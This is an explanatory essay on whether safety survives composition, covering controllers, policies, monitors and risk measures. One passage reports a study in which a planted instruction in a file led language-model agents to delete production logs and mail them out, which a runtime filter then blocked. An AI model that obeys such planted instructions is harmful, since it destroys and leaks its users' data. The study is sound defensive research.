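# Does combining individually safe components yield a safe system?

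## What does it mean to ask whether safety survives combination?

Engineers rarely build an AI system as one piece. A chatbot may pass its answers through several filters, and a coding agent may hand part of its work to other agents. A component is any part that engineers can specify and test alone, such as a controller, a model, an agent or a monitor. Composition is any rule for building one system out of several components. Testing each component alone takes far less work than testing every system they could form, so it matters whether the results of those tests also hold for the whole system.

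The question is older than AI agents. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, asked it about computer security: if one system has property X, another has property Y, and construction Z joins them, what properties does the result have? For safety there is a simpler version. A set is closed under an operation when the operation, applied to members of the set, always gives another member. The even numbers are closed under addition, while 3 + 5 = 8 shows that the odd numbers are not. Write $S$ for the set of safe components and $\circ$ for a way of combining two of them. Safety survives the combination if

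$$a \in S \ \text{ and } \ b \in S \;\Rightarrow\; a \circ b \in S \qquad \text{for every } a \text{ and } b.$$

One counterexample refutes the claim that combining any two safe components yields a safe system, whereas a proof has to cover every pair. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, frames the safety of AI agents as such a claim and proves that safe sets of capabilities are not closed under union, so pooling the capabilities of two safe agents can produce an unsafe set. The claim also assumes that both components are safe by the same standard. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) shows that controllers certified for different safe sets can fail when composed.

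### Two valves and a tank

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres and is fed by two valves, each certified to release at most 60 litres. Neither valve can fill the tank alone, but together they can release 120 litres and overflow it by 20, even though each stays within its limit. The amounts the tank can hold, from 0 to 100 litres, are not closed under addition, because two of them can add up to more than 100.

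Two valves certified at 40 litres would have been safe together, so knowing that each valve is safe alone does not settle whether the pair is safe. *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality* (2016) calls a property compositional if its value for the whole is a function of its values for the parts, as with mass, and emergent otherwise. By that definition, the maximum release is compositional, because the litres add up, and the verdict "safe" is emergent. By writing only "safe" on the certificate, the inspector left out the maximum release, which is needed to judge the pair.

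Adding a component can also make an unsafe system safe. A valve that can release 150 litres is unsafe on this tank, but a float that shuts the inlet at 90 litres makes it safe. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) did much the same for software agents built on language models, which act by issuing commands called tool calls. It placed a filter between the agent and a simulated file system. The filter listed the calls permitted in each situation and blocked any others, so the agent had to choose again. Seven controllers, one scripted and six built on small Qwen2.5 models, ran 150 episodes each. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

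Without the filter, the worst controller ended 84.7% of its episodes in an unsafe state. With it, none of the seven controllers did so in 1,050 episodes. Without the filter, the attack succeeded against the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The filter blocked the planted deletions without changing the model, which completed as many tasks as before. Safe components are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a safe system.

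These are weak models by the standards of late 2026, but the guarantee does not depend on the model. It covers any controller that executes only calls the filter permits, provided that the filter's short description of the situation captures everything relevant to what happens next. Baheri and Wei can test that assumption on logs but cannot prove it. A filter also does not make a model competent. In one setting, the smallest model began every episode with a forbidden call and never finished the task.

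### Five ways of combining

Blending mixes the outputs of several controllers into one command. Model merging combines the weights (the learned numbers) of several models with the same architecture arithmetically to make one model. Routing sends each input to a few of the available components. In a mixture of experts, for example, a router inside the model sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of many sub-networks. Chaining gives one component's output to another, as when an orchestrator, the agent that divides up a task and makes decisions, delegates work to sub-agents. Monitoring adds components that inspect inputs, outputs or actions and flag or block the harmful ones. Monitors can work in parallel, where they all inspect the same item, or in series, where each inspects only what the previous one let through.

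Blending and merging both use convex combinations, which are weighted averages whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, commands of 4 and 8 give 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7. The result always lies between the things averaged, but that doesn't guarantee it is safe. A set is convex when it contains every convex combination of its members, so asking whether blending preserves safety means asking whether the safe set is convex.

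The effect of blending two policies depends on whether we average their actions or their probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A thermostat follows a very simple policy, and a language-model agent follows one whose state is the whole transcript so far. Averaging the actions of two policies can produce an action that neither would have taken. Averaging their probabilities is the same as tossing a weighted coin at each step to decide which policy to follow, so at least one of the policies might have chosen each action, though the sequence of actions may be new.

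### What a claim of safety can mean

People use "safe" for claims of different logical types, and these do not behave alike under composition.

The strictest claim is that a bad event never happens on any run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading from a file. The system satisfies this rule exactly when each of its runs does, so one can check each run separately. Computer scientists use the term "safety property" only for claims of this sort.

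Other claims limit an average or a probability. Baheri and Wei certify, at a chosen confidence level, that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is below a set limit. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of requiring the mean response time over all runs to be under one second. A few very slow runs are acceptable if they are rare enough, so a run cannot be judged without knowing about the others. Clean test records support only this type of claim. If 1,050 episodes produce no unsafe outcome, the average rate is at most 0.29% at 95% confidence, which is much weaker than showing that unsafe outcomes never happen.

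Secrecy depends on how a system's runs compare with one another. Noninterference, the best-known secrecy claim, requires that runs differing only in a secret look the same to an observer who isn't allowed to know it. An assistant that serves two customers meets this requirement if nothing in one customer's files changes what the other sees. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing determining which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Without the first two options, the program always outputs the secret, even though every remaining run was already possible. A claim that something bad never happens can't break this way, because removing runs from a system can't add a bad one.

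Suppose a system picks one of two safe components at random at the start and runs it to the end. If neither component ever produces the bad event, the system never does. If each produces it with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so does the system, because its probability is an average of theirs. But if the system instead runs both components on the same job, the probability that at least one produces the bad event can reach $2\varepsilon$, or $n\varepsilon$ for $n$ components.

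Secrecy can fail when two secure components are combined into a system that runs one or the other. *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (2025) proves this for a family of noninterference properties, including when the choice is random. For example, suppose one system only posts a public notice and another only carries out a secret step. Neither leaks anything on its own. But if a combined system does one or the other, anyone who waits for the notice and never sees it can infer that the secret step took place.

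Whether safety survives also depends on how the components are connected. McLean found that secrecy properties generally survive when two systems run side by side or when one feeds the next, but generally do not survive feedback, where outputs return as inputs. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference composes when there is no feedback, and gave a special method for composing systems with feedback. Agents that answer one another's messages are in a feedback loop, so the proof for systems without feedback does not cover them.

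### Three views

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is an emergent property of systems and that individual components don't have it. An engineer can establish how reliably a valve meets its specification by examining it alone, but Leveson considers it meaningless to call the valve safe without saying what plant it belongs to. Her strongest example is the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown, as its engineers had been told it should, and shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though every part had performed as specified.

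Leveson says that studying parts separately rests on several assumptions. The parts must operate independently, so that separating them does not distort the analysis, and each must behave alone as it does in the whole, with no feedback loops or other nonlinear interactions between them. The interactions must also be simple enough to study apart from the parts, and two at a time. The tank fails the two-at-a-time condition, because any two of its three valves can safely add 40 litres each, for a total of 80, but all three together add 120 and overflow it. Leveson grants that the assumptions hold for much of physics, including structural mechanics, but she argues that complex software has too many interactions to analyse completely and too much structure to treat statistically.

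Several writers apply the argument to AI. The engineer Jeffrey Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, holds that a model is a component and that only systems can be safe or unsafe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor largely agree in *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email whose link leads somewhere malicious, and the model that writes the text has no access to the page behind the link. They admit exceptions, such as sexual abuse material involving children, which is harmful in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protective measures belong in the model even if others belong around it. Current practice is similarly divided. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, while work on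 frontier models typically addresses dangers beyond any particular application.

Taken literally, Leveson's position would make the set $S$ empty, leaving no safe components to ask the closure question about. We can avoid this by first specifying the surroundings and the harm. Each of the two valves was safe only relative to a 100-litre tank, and "safe component" makes sense as shorthand for a component that passes a stated test in stated surroundings. This accepts Leveson's main point, but it doesn't rule out using guarantees about parts to support a guarantee about the whole.

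Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs and designs, try to write down a component's surroundings. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of frameworks in which every interface specifies what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its environment. Such a pair is called a contract, and contracts combine when the guarantees on one side cover the assumptions on the other. In these terms, the lander had a faulty interface because the software assumed that a leg signal meant ground contact, which the legs did not guarantee.

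An interface's weak point is that it covers only the interactions somebody thought to include. Spera stresses that the two agents in his proof reach a forbidden result although neither breaks a guarantee. There is also a technical limit. McLean showed that a well-known composition principle by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport applies only to claims that can be checked one run at a time, so it doesn't cover secrecy. Incer and colleagues set out to close that gap with a richer kind of contract.

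The redundancy view requires less of the parts. Its supporters expect each layer of protection to be imperfect and rely on the next layer to catch what it misses. Snover, despite his doubts about safe components, gives the example of cheap disks, which are all bound to fail but can store data dependably if one copies it across distant sites. He also gives the standard objection that layers can fail together. One hurricane could destroy two data centres if both were in Miami, so extra layers help to the extent that they fail at different times.

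Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe an older dispute over whether redundancy makes systems safer. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control listed extensive redundancy among the practices that keep such organisations safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that redundant devices add complexity and encourage people to take risks. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's objection compelling but reject his conclusion that accidents in complex, tightly linked systems are inevitable. They rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly approaches, and prefer removing hazards or loosening the links between parts. In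 their view, air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors that barely interact.

AI developers already use many layers of safeguards, including input filters, output monitors and identity checks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) warns that these layers may interact in ways that analysing each one separately would miss, and applies STPA, a hazard-analysis method of Leveson's, to the whole system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) favours her approach, but lists as an open question whether it will prove as useful for AI as it has elsewhere.

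## Is a blend of two safe controllers safe?

An assisted wheelchair may average two commands, one from the user's joystick and one from a navigation program. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes this averaging as the usual method in shared control, where a person and a program steer one machine together. If the two commands are $u_1$ and $u_2$, the machine receives

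$$u = (1-\mu)\,u_1 + \mu\,u_2,$$

where the weight $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1 and may change from moment to moment. If the safe commands at each moment form a convex set, the blend is safe whatever the weight. Control theory supplies a condition that guarantees this, provided that both controllers meet it for the same safe set.

### Two controllers with the same barrier

The condition applies to systems of the form

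$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u .$$

Here $x$ is the state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, $\dot x$ is its rate of change, and $u$ is the input that the controller sets. $f(x)$ is the rate of change with no input, and $g(x)$ determines how the input affects that rate. Doubling the input doubles its effect, which is roughly true of the thrust on a spacecraft or the torque on a robot's joint.

A control barrier function $h$ marks out the safe set, because it is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. The controller must choose inputs that satisfy

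$$\dot h(x,u) = \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. So $h$ may fall quickly while the system is far from the edge of the safe set, but more slowly as the edge gets closer, and not at all on the edge itself. Suppose $h$ is a drone's distance from a wall in metres and $\alpha(h)=h$. Two metres from the wall, the drone may approach at up to 2 metres per second. Half a metre away, the limit is 0.5 metres per second.

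van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, restate the central theorem. If $h$ is a control barrier function, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition at every safe state makes the safe set invariant, so a system that starts inside it never leaves.

At any one state, everything in the condition except $u$ is a fixed number, so the condition is a linear inequality in $u$. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) writes out the set of inputs that satisfy it. As long as the input affects $h$ at all, this set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces are convex. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ both satisfy the condition, then

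$$\dot h\big(x,(1-\mu)u_1+\mu u_2\big) = (1-\mu)\,\dot h(x,u_1)+\mu\,\dot h(x,u_2) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)),$$

and that line is the whole proof. The weight can depend on the state, because the argument works at each state separately. If the machine's physical limits also form a convex set, as when each motor has a minimum and a maximum, the blend respects those too. The two controllers don't even need the same $\alpha$. If one of them approaches the edge more boldly than the other, the blend satisfies the condition with the larger of the two functions. What they must share is $h$.

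*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states the theorem for Lipschitz continuous controllers, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state. Without this property, the equations of motion may have several solutions, some of them unsafe. One example is the system $\dot x = u$ with the safe set $x \ge 0$ and a controller that outputs 0 when $x \ge 0$ and $-\sqrt{-x}$ when $x<0$. This controller satisfies the barrier condition at every safe state. Starting from $x=0$, the system can stay there forever, but $x(t) = -t^2/4$ also solves the equation and leaves the safe set immediately. A blend of two Lipschitz controllers is smooth enough if the weight is also Lipschitz, but the guarantee can fail if the weight jumps.

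The proof also needs the input to act linearly. If $\dot x = u^2 - 1$ and the safe set is again $x \ge 0$, inputs of 1 and −1 both hold the system still at $x = 0$, but their average, 0, pushes it out of the safe set. When the input does act linearly, the inputs that satisfy several barriers still form a convex set, although *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that the conditions must be satisfiable together.

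### A blend with a backup

van Wijk and colleagues also describe a blend, taken from earlier work, in which only one of the controllers has to be safe. The nominal controller does the job and may be unsafe. The backup controller does something simple, such as braking, and engineers verify that it keeps the system inside some small safe set. While the machine runs, software simulates what would happen if the backup took over now. If the simulated system stays safe and ends up in the small set, the current state is recoverable. The recoverable states form a larger set, which is invariant under the backup.

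The weight on the backup depends on how much margin the simulation leaves. Writing $h_I(x)$ for the smallest margin along the simulated path, van Wijk and colleagues give the example

$$\mu(x) = e^{-\eta \max\{h_I(x),\,0\}},$$

with $\eta$ a positive constant. When the margin is large, the backup has almost no influence. At the edge of the recoverable set the margin is zero, so $\mu = 1$ and the blend is simply the backup, which keeps the system inside. This proof makes no use of half-spaces. The blend is safe because the safe controller has full control at the only places where safety is at stake.

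A blended controller can still behave badly. In one simulation, a cart must not cross a line, and its acceleration is limited to 1 unit in either direction. The nominal controller accelerates towards the line at full power, while the backup brakes at full power. Under the blended controller, the cart reaches the line and then oscillates there as the two controllers work against each other.

The same thing happened with a simulated aircraft flying at 200 metres per second beside a virtual fence. The nominal controller steered towards a point behind the fence and the backup flew a steady turn. The aircraft never crossed the fence, but the weight kept switching between 0 and 1, and the aircraft rolled back and forth. The safe set covered only the aircraft's position, so the rolling did not count as a violation.

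The remedy computes, at each instant, the smallest weight on the backup that satisfies the barrier conditions. This removed the oscillations in both simulations. It also takes less computation than searching over all possible inputs. For the aircraft, it required solving 24 differential equations at each step instead of 72. However, the controller can choose only among blends of the two commands, even when some other input would work better.

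### Two ways around an obstacle

Suppose a robot stands three metres from the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of one metre. One controller steers it towards a point two metres to the left of the centre, and another steers it towards a point two metres to the right. Each path clears the obstacle by more than half a metre. But an even blend of the two velocities cancels their sideways parts, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle. If the controllers hold their headings, any weight between about 24% and 76% on the left-hand controller causes a collision.

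Trautman pointed out that averaging two safe trajectories can produce an unsafe one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, later automated the search for failures of shared control. They simulated a robot arm that helps a person reach for an object, and used an algorithm that collects many different failures instead of a single worst case. The scenarios found for linear blending confirmed earlier theoretical findings. They also used a real arm to reproduce some of the scenarios from their searches.

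This is consistent with the half-space theorem, because the two controllers have different barriers. The left-hand and right-hand controllers are safe on corridors of states that pass the obstacle on the left and right, respectively. Both corridors contain the starting point, but each controller satisfies only the condition for its own corridor there. The blended command need not satisfy either condition, and it takes the robot out of both corridors.

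If both controllers had satisfied one barrier condition based on distance from the obstacle, the blend would have been safe. At the obstacle's edge, directly in front of it, neither controller could have moved the robot forward, so their average couldn't have either. Blending two mirror-image controllers would have stopped the robot in front of the obstacle. That result is safe but useless, which shows that the theorem guarantees only the property that $h$ describes.

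Trautman argues that blending fails because averaging discards information too early. He models the plans of the person and the program as probability distributions. When there is an obstacle ahead, two routes around it are likely, so each distribution has two peaks with a valley between them. Linear blending follows from his more general model only if each distribution has a single peak. He proposes keeping all the candidate routes open and choosing the one that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the user.

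Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, kept the averaging and added a barrier afterwards. A person and a program each propose a position for a robot's hand. The program's weight shrinks when the two proposals are far apart, which makes a collision like the one above less likely but doesn't rule it out. A solver then works out the joint angles for the blended target, treating distance from obstacles as a hard constraint. Guler and colleagues compared this solver with one that ignored obstacles and another that only penalised closeness to them.

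In every scenario tested, the hard constraint reduced the time spent too close to obstacles without hurting task performance. Ten people who tried the system in virtual reality also reported feeling safer and trusting it more. The guarantee is only approximate because the solver works in discrete steps and satisfies the constraint only up to a numerical tolerance. Still, with the barrier placed after the blend, the two sources no longer need to share one.

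### Two stable controllers with an unstable average

Blending can fail without any obstacle. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give an example in which the state is a list of three numbers that changes in discrete steps:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad u_t = -K x_t .$$

The matrix $K$, called the feedback gain, is the controller. Fazel and colleagues set both $A$ and $B$ to the 3 by 3 identity matrix, so the state after each step is $(I-K)x_t$. For their two gains,

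$$I-K_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0&10\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&0&0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
I-K_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0&10&0\\ 0&0&0\\ 1&0&0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A system like this is stable, meaning that every disturbance dies out, when all the eigenvalues of its matrix are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Both of these matrices have all three eigenvalues at 0, and either controller brings any starting state to exactly zero within three steps. The average of the two gains gives

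$$I-\tfrac12(K_1+K_2) = \begin{bmatrix} 0&5&5\\ 0.5&0&0\\ 0.5&0&0 \end{bmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $0$, $\sqrt5$ and $-\sqrt5$. Since $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, the averaged controller is unstable.

After a disturbance moves the state to $(1,0,0)$, $K_1$ takes it to $(0,1,0)$ and then to zero, while $K_2$ takes it to $(0,0,1)$ and then to zero. Their average takes it to $(0,\,0.5,\,0.5)$, then $(5,0,0)$, then $(0,\,2.5,\,2.5)$, then $(25,0,0)$, and the state keeps growing fivefold every two steps. Suppose "safe" means that no coordinate ever exceeds 10 in size, starting from coordinates of at most 1. Both controllers meet that requirement from every such start, but the average breaks it on the fourth step.

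The matrices also show why. Under $K_1$, a disturbance passes from the third coordinate to the first, growing tenfold, and then to the second, where it disappears. Under $K_2$, it passes from the second coordinate to the first, again growing tenfold, and then to the third, where it disappears. Each controller is safe because its path ends, but averaging joins the two paths into a loop, so a disturbance that leaves the first coordinate returns to it larger.

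As with the obstacle, the two controllers have no certificate in common. Each has a convex measure of the state's size that shrinks at every step, but no single measure works for both. If one did, it would also shrink under the average of the two controllers, and the average would be stable.

Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019), in *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, studied the set of stabilising gains for linear systems with one input. For continuous-time systems with two state variables, the set is convex, so averaging two stabilising gains is safe. With more variables, the set is generally not convex. The difference comes from the polynomial whose roots determine stability. For two variables, the polynomial is $z^2 + az + b$, and the system is stable when $a$ and $b$ are both positive, which averaging preserves. For three, it is $z^3 + az^2 + bz + c$, and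 stability requires positive coefficients and $ab > c$. The coefficients $(1,\,1,\,0.9)$ and $(10,\,10,\,99)$ both pass, since $1 > 0.9$ and $100 > 99$. Their average, $(5.5,\,5.5,\,49.95)$, fails because $5.5 \times 5.5 = 30.25$, which is less than $49.95$.

Bu and colleagues also proved that, when the controller sees the full state, the set of stabilising gains is connected. One can therefore move gradually from any stabilising gain to any other without passing through a destabilising one, though not always in a straight line. Fazel and colleagues found that gradient descent, which improves a controller by small steps, still reaches the best gain from any stabilising start. In these linear systems, averaging the gains is the same as averaging the commands. In neural networks, averaging the weights is not the same as averaging the commands, so it needs separate treatment.

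### Limits on expected cost

Many requirements on learned policies limit an average instead of forbidding an event. The standard model for these requirements is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The constrained version adds one or more costs, such as one unit for each second spent above the speed limit. A policy $\pi$ is safe if, for every cost, the expected total $J(\pi)$ is at most a limit $\xi$.

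Totals of this kind become easy to combine once we describe a policy by what it does over a whole run. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big],$$

the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with step $t$ counting for $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy always brakes at a certain junction at steps 0 and 2 and at no other time, the entry for braking there is $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$. The expected total cost is then a weighted sum, $J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

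Because that sum is linear, safety survives averaging. If a policy's occupancy measure is $\lambda\rho_1 + (1-\lambda)\rho_2$, its cost is

$$\lambda J(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)J(\pi_2) \;\le\; \lambda\xi + (1-\lambda)\xi = \xi .$$

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a slightly more general version in Lemma 1 of *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They track the expected totals of a few features, such as speed or closeness to other cars, instead of counting every state and action, and they assume that each cost is a weighted sum of these features. Their Theorem 1 extends the result to any number of policies. Given a collection of safe demonstrations, every policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the demonstrations' totals is also safe.

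Their method, CoCoRL, uses this theorem to act safely without knowing the limits. Suppose one safe driver has 4 units of speeding and no tailgating, and another has 4 units of tailgating and no speeding. A policy with 2 units of each lies halfway between them, so it must satisfy any limits that both drivers satisfy. A policy with 3 units of each might not, because the unknown limit could be 4 units of speeding and tailgating combined. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe from the demonstrations alone.

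In a driving simulator with a four-way junction, CoCoRL learned from demonstrations of left and right turns only, and then had to go straight on. It searched for a new policy whose feature totals fell within the range that the demonstrations covered. Averaging a left turn and a right turn at the steering wheel would instead have repeated the obstacle problem. Every policy the search found satisfied the true constraints, and with about 200 demonstrations the policies also performed well. When the search found nothing, the car waited in front of the junction, which is safe but earns no reward.

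Rival methods, which inferred the drivers' goals and then pursued them, usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. In another test, CoCoRL learned among very defensive drivers and then drove among very aggressive ones. It stayed within the constraints, but policies copied directly from the demonstrations became unsafe.

These results require safe demonstrations and features that capture everything the costs depend on. If closeness to cyclists isn't one of the features, averaging gives no protection against driving too close to them. Estimating the totals from a finite number of runs also leaves a small chance of exceeding the limits. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only expected totals, so an occasional run can still go far over the limit.

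### Tossing one coin or many

Averaging two policies' occupancy measures is different from averaging what the policies would do at each step. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) defines a mixing policy as one that picks a policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. The mixing policy's occupancy measure is the average of the original policies' occupancy measures, so it satisfies every limit on expected cost that they all satisfy.

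A common way to combine commands that have no midpoint is to choose one at random at each step. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a person who commands "up" while the program commands "right". No command lies between the two, so the blend has to be random. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) defines linear blending for this setting, with a weight at each state that sets how much the person's and the program's choices count.

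Whether a blend of two safe policies is safe can depend on when the agent chooses between them. In a task with two steps, the agent goes left or right at each step. Left-left and right-right are safe, while left-right and right-left end in a fall. One policy always goes left and another always goes right, so neither ever falls. If the agent tosses a coin once and follows the chosen policy to the end, it never falls either. If it averages the two policies' probabilities, it goes left or right with equal chances at each step, as if it tossed the coin again each time, and it falls half the time.

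The averaged policy fails because it gives weight to choices that the original policies never had to make. After a step to the left, the always-right policy would go right and fall. That flaw never showed up while the policy ran alone, because it never went left to begin with. The occupancy measure leaves out such untested choices, since a policy's entries are zero for every state it never reaches. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for turning an occupancy measure back into a policy. For the average of two measures, it reads

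$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\lambda\rho_1(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\rho_2(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\big[\lambda\rho_1(s,a')+(1-\lambda)\rho_2(s,a')\big]} .$$

In the two-step task with equal weights, this policy chooses at random on the first step. After a step to the left, only the always-left policy has any occupancy in the resulting state, so the combined policy goes left again. It never falls, and it doesn't have to store the result of a coin toss, because its action depends only on the current state.

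Li and colleagues use the same averaging in learning. Their algorithm tries out many policies, all of which satisfy the limits with high probability, and returns the policy whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs. It requires at least one known policy that meets the limits with some margin. The averaging also requires random policies, since a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state generally can't reproduce the average.

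The same distinction applies to language models, which produce text one token at a time. If a system picks one of two models at random for each conversation, users see only conversations that one of the models could have produced alone. If the system instead averages the two models' probabilities for every token, it can produce a partial answer that one of them would never have started, and perhaps nobody has tested how that model would continue it.

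When several agents randomize between safe joint policies, they also need to share the same coin flip. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which two agents each choose action 1 or action 2, and a cost of 1 arises only if both choose action 2. The cost is zero if one agent always chooses action 1 and the other always chooses action 2, whichever agent takes which action. It stays zero if a shared coin flip assigns these roles. But if each agent flips its own fair coin to choose an action, both choose action 2 a quarter of the time.

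Alatur and colleagues show that this can make a standard method for finding safe policies give wrong answers. The method replaces each limit with a penalty for cost and tunes its size. For a single agent, it gives the correct optimal value. In their game, with the expected cost capped at 0.5, independent agents can earn a reward of at most about 3.09. The penalty method gives 3.5, and one of the solutions it accepts has both agents always choosing action 2, which incurs twice the permitted cost.

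### Limits on the worst cases

Even a single coin toss can break a limit on the worst outcomes. Banks and their regulators often use a measure called expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 10% of cases, say, or the worst 1%. Suppose a policy counts as safe if its average cost in the worst 10% of runs is at most 1. Policy A always costs 1, so it just passes. Policy B costs 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Its worst 10% of runs consists of the 1% that cost 10 and another 9% that cost nothing, which also averages to 1:

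$$\frac{0.01\times 10 + 0.09\times 0}{0.10} = 1 .$$

Now toss a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between them. A run costs 10 with probability 0.005 and 1 with probability 0.5. The worst 10% of runs therefore consists of the 0.5% that cost 10 and another 9.5% that cost 1, for an average of

$$\frac{0.005\times 10 + 0.095\times 1}{0.10} = 1.45 .$$

Both policies pass, but their mixture exceeds the limit by 45%. B passed only because most of the runs in its worst 10% had no loss. In the mixture, runs of A replace those runs. Tselishchev (2019) proves in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* that the expected shortfall of a mixture is never lower than the weighted average of the originals' shortfalls, and can be higher.

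If costs are never negative and both policies meet the same limit, an even mixture can exceed that limit by at most 50%. We can split the mixture's worst 10% of runs by the policy that produced them. One policy supplies at most half of these runs, so it adds at most half the limit to their average cost. The other may supply almost all of them, but it still adds at most the whole limit. An engineer who plans to choose between two policies by a fair coin toss can therefore keep the mixture within the limit by holding each policy to two-thirds of it.

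Dividing each job between the policies works better than choosing one at random. If A and B each handle half of every job and incur half their usual cost, a run costs 5.5 with probability 0.01 and 0.5 otherwise. The average over the worst 10% is exactly 1, so the combination passes. In general, sharing a risk never gives a higher expected shortfall than choosing at random who bears it, which Tselishchev calls a principle of diversification.

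Other limits on bad outcomes still hold when a coin flip chooses between the controllers. Value-at-risk is the level of loss that a policy exceeds only with some small probability, such as 10%. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) reports that this measure is neither convex nor concave under mixing, so a mixture's value can be above or below the average of the originals'. But if A and B each have losses above 5 in at most 10% of runs, so does any mixture of them. This doesn't limit how large the losses in that 10% can be.

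## Is it safe to hand over from one safe controller to another?

A walking robot may use one controller on flat ground and another on stepping stones. Engineers call this sequential composition, where one controller runs for a while and then another takes over from whatever state the robot is in. Only one controller is in charge at a time, so their outputs are not averaged. But a handover can still produce behaviour that neither controller would produce alone, because the new controller may start from a state it would never have reached by itself.

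### A drone between floor and ceiling

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (Ahmad and Leahy) shows how handing over from one safe controller to another can be unsafe in a system with one state variable, $\dot x = u$, where $u$ lies between −1 and 1. For example, $x$ could be the height in metres of a drone in a room one metre high. The floor controller, with barrier $h_1 = x$, keeps the drone at or above 0, and the ceiling controller, with barrier $h_2 = 1 - x$, keeps it at or below 1.

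The drone starts at 0.5, and the floor controller runs for two seconds with a nominal command to climb at full speed. The controller's barrier condition, $u \ge -\alpha x$, limits only the drone's descent speed, so the drone climbs to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. It passes the ceiling after half a second, yet the floor controller's guarantee holds throughout. When the ceiling controller takes over, the drone is already outside the set where that controller's guarantee applies.

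An earlier handover doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the ceiling controller takes over after 0.4 seconds, when the drone is at 0.9 and within both limits. If its nominal command is to descend at full speed, the drone is at −1.1 two seconds later, outside the other controller's limit. Checking the state at the handover isn't enough, because each controller enforces only its own limit while it runs.

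Such a check is enough if the system only has to stay in one safe set or the other. *SafeSpace* points out that if one controller can keep a system inside set A and another can keep it inside set B, the system can always stay inside the union of A and B. The only requirement is that any handover is to a controller whose safe set contains the current state. Roboticists have long chained controllers in a similar way, using regions called funnels. Each controller guides the robot from anywhere in its funnel to a small target area, which must lie inside the next controller's funnel.

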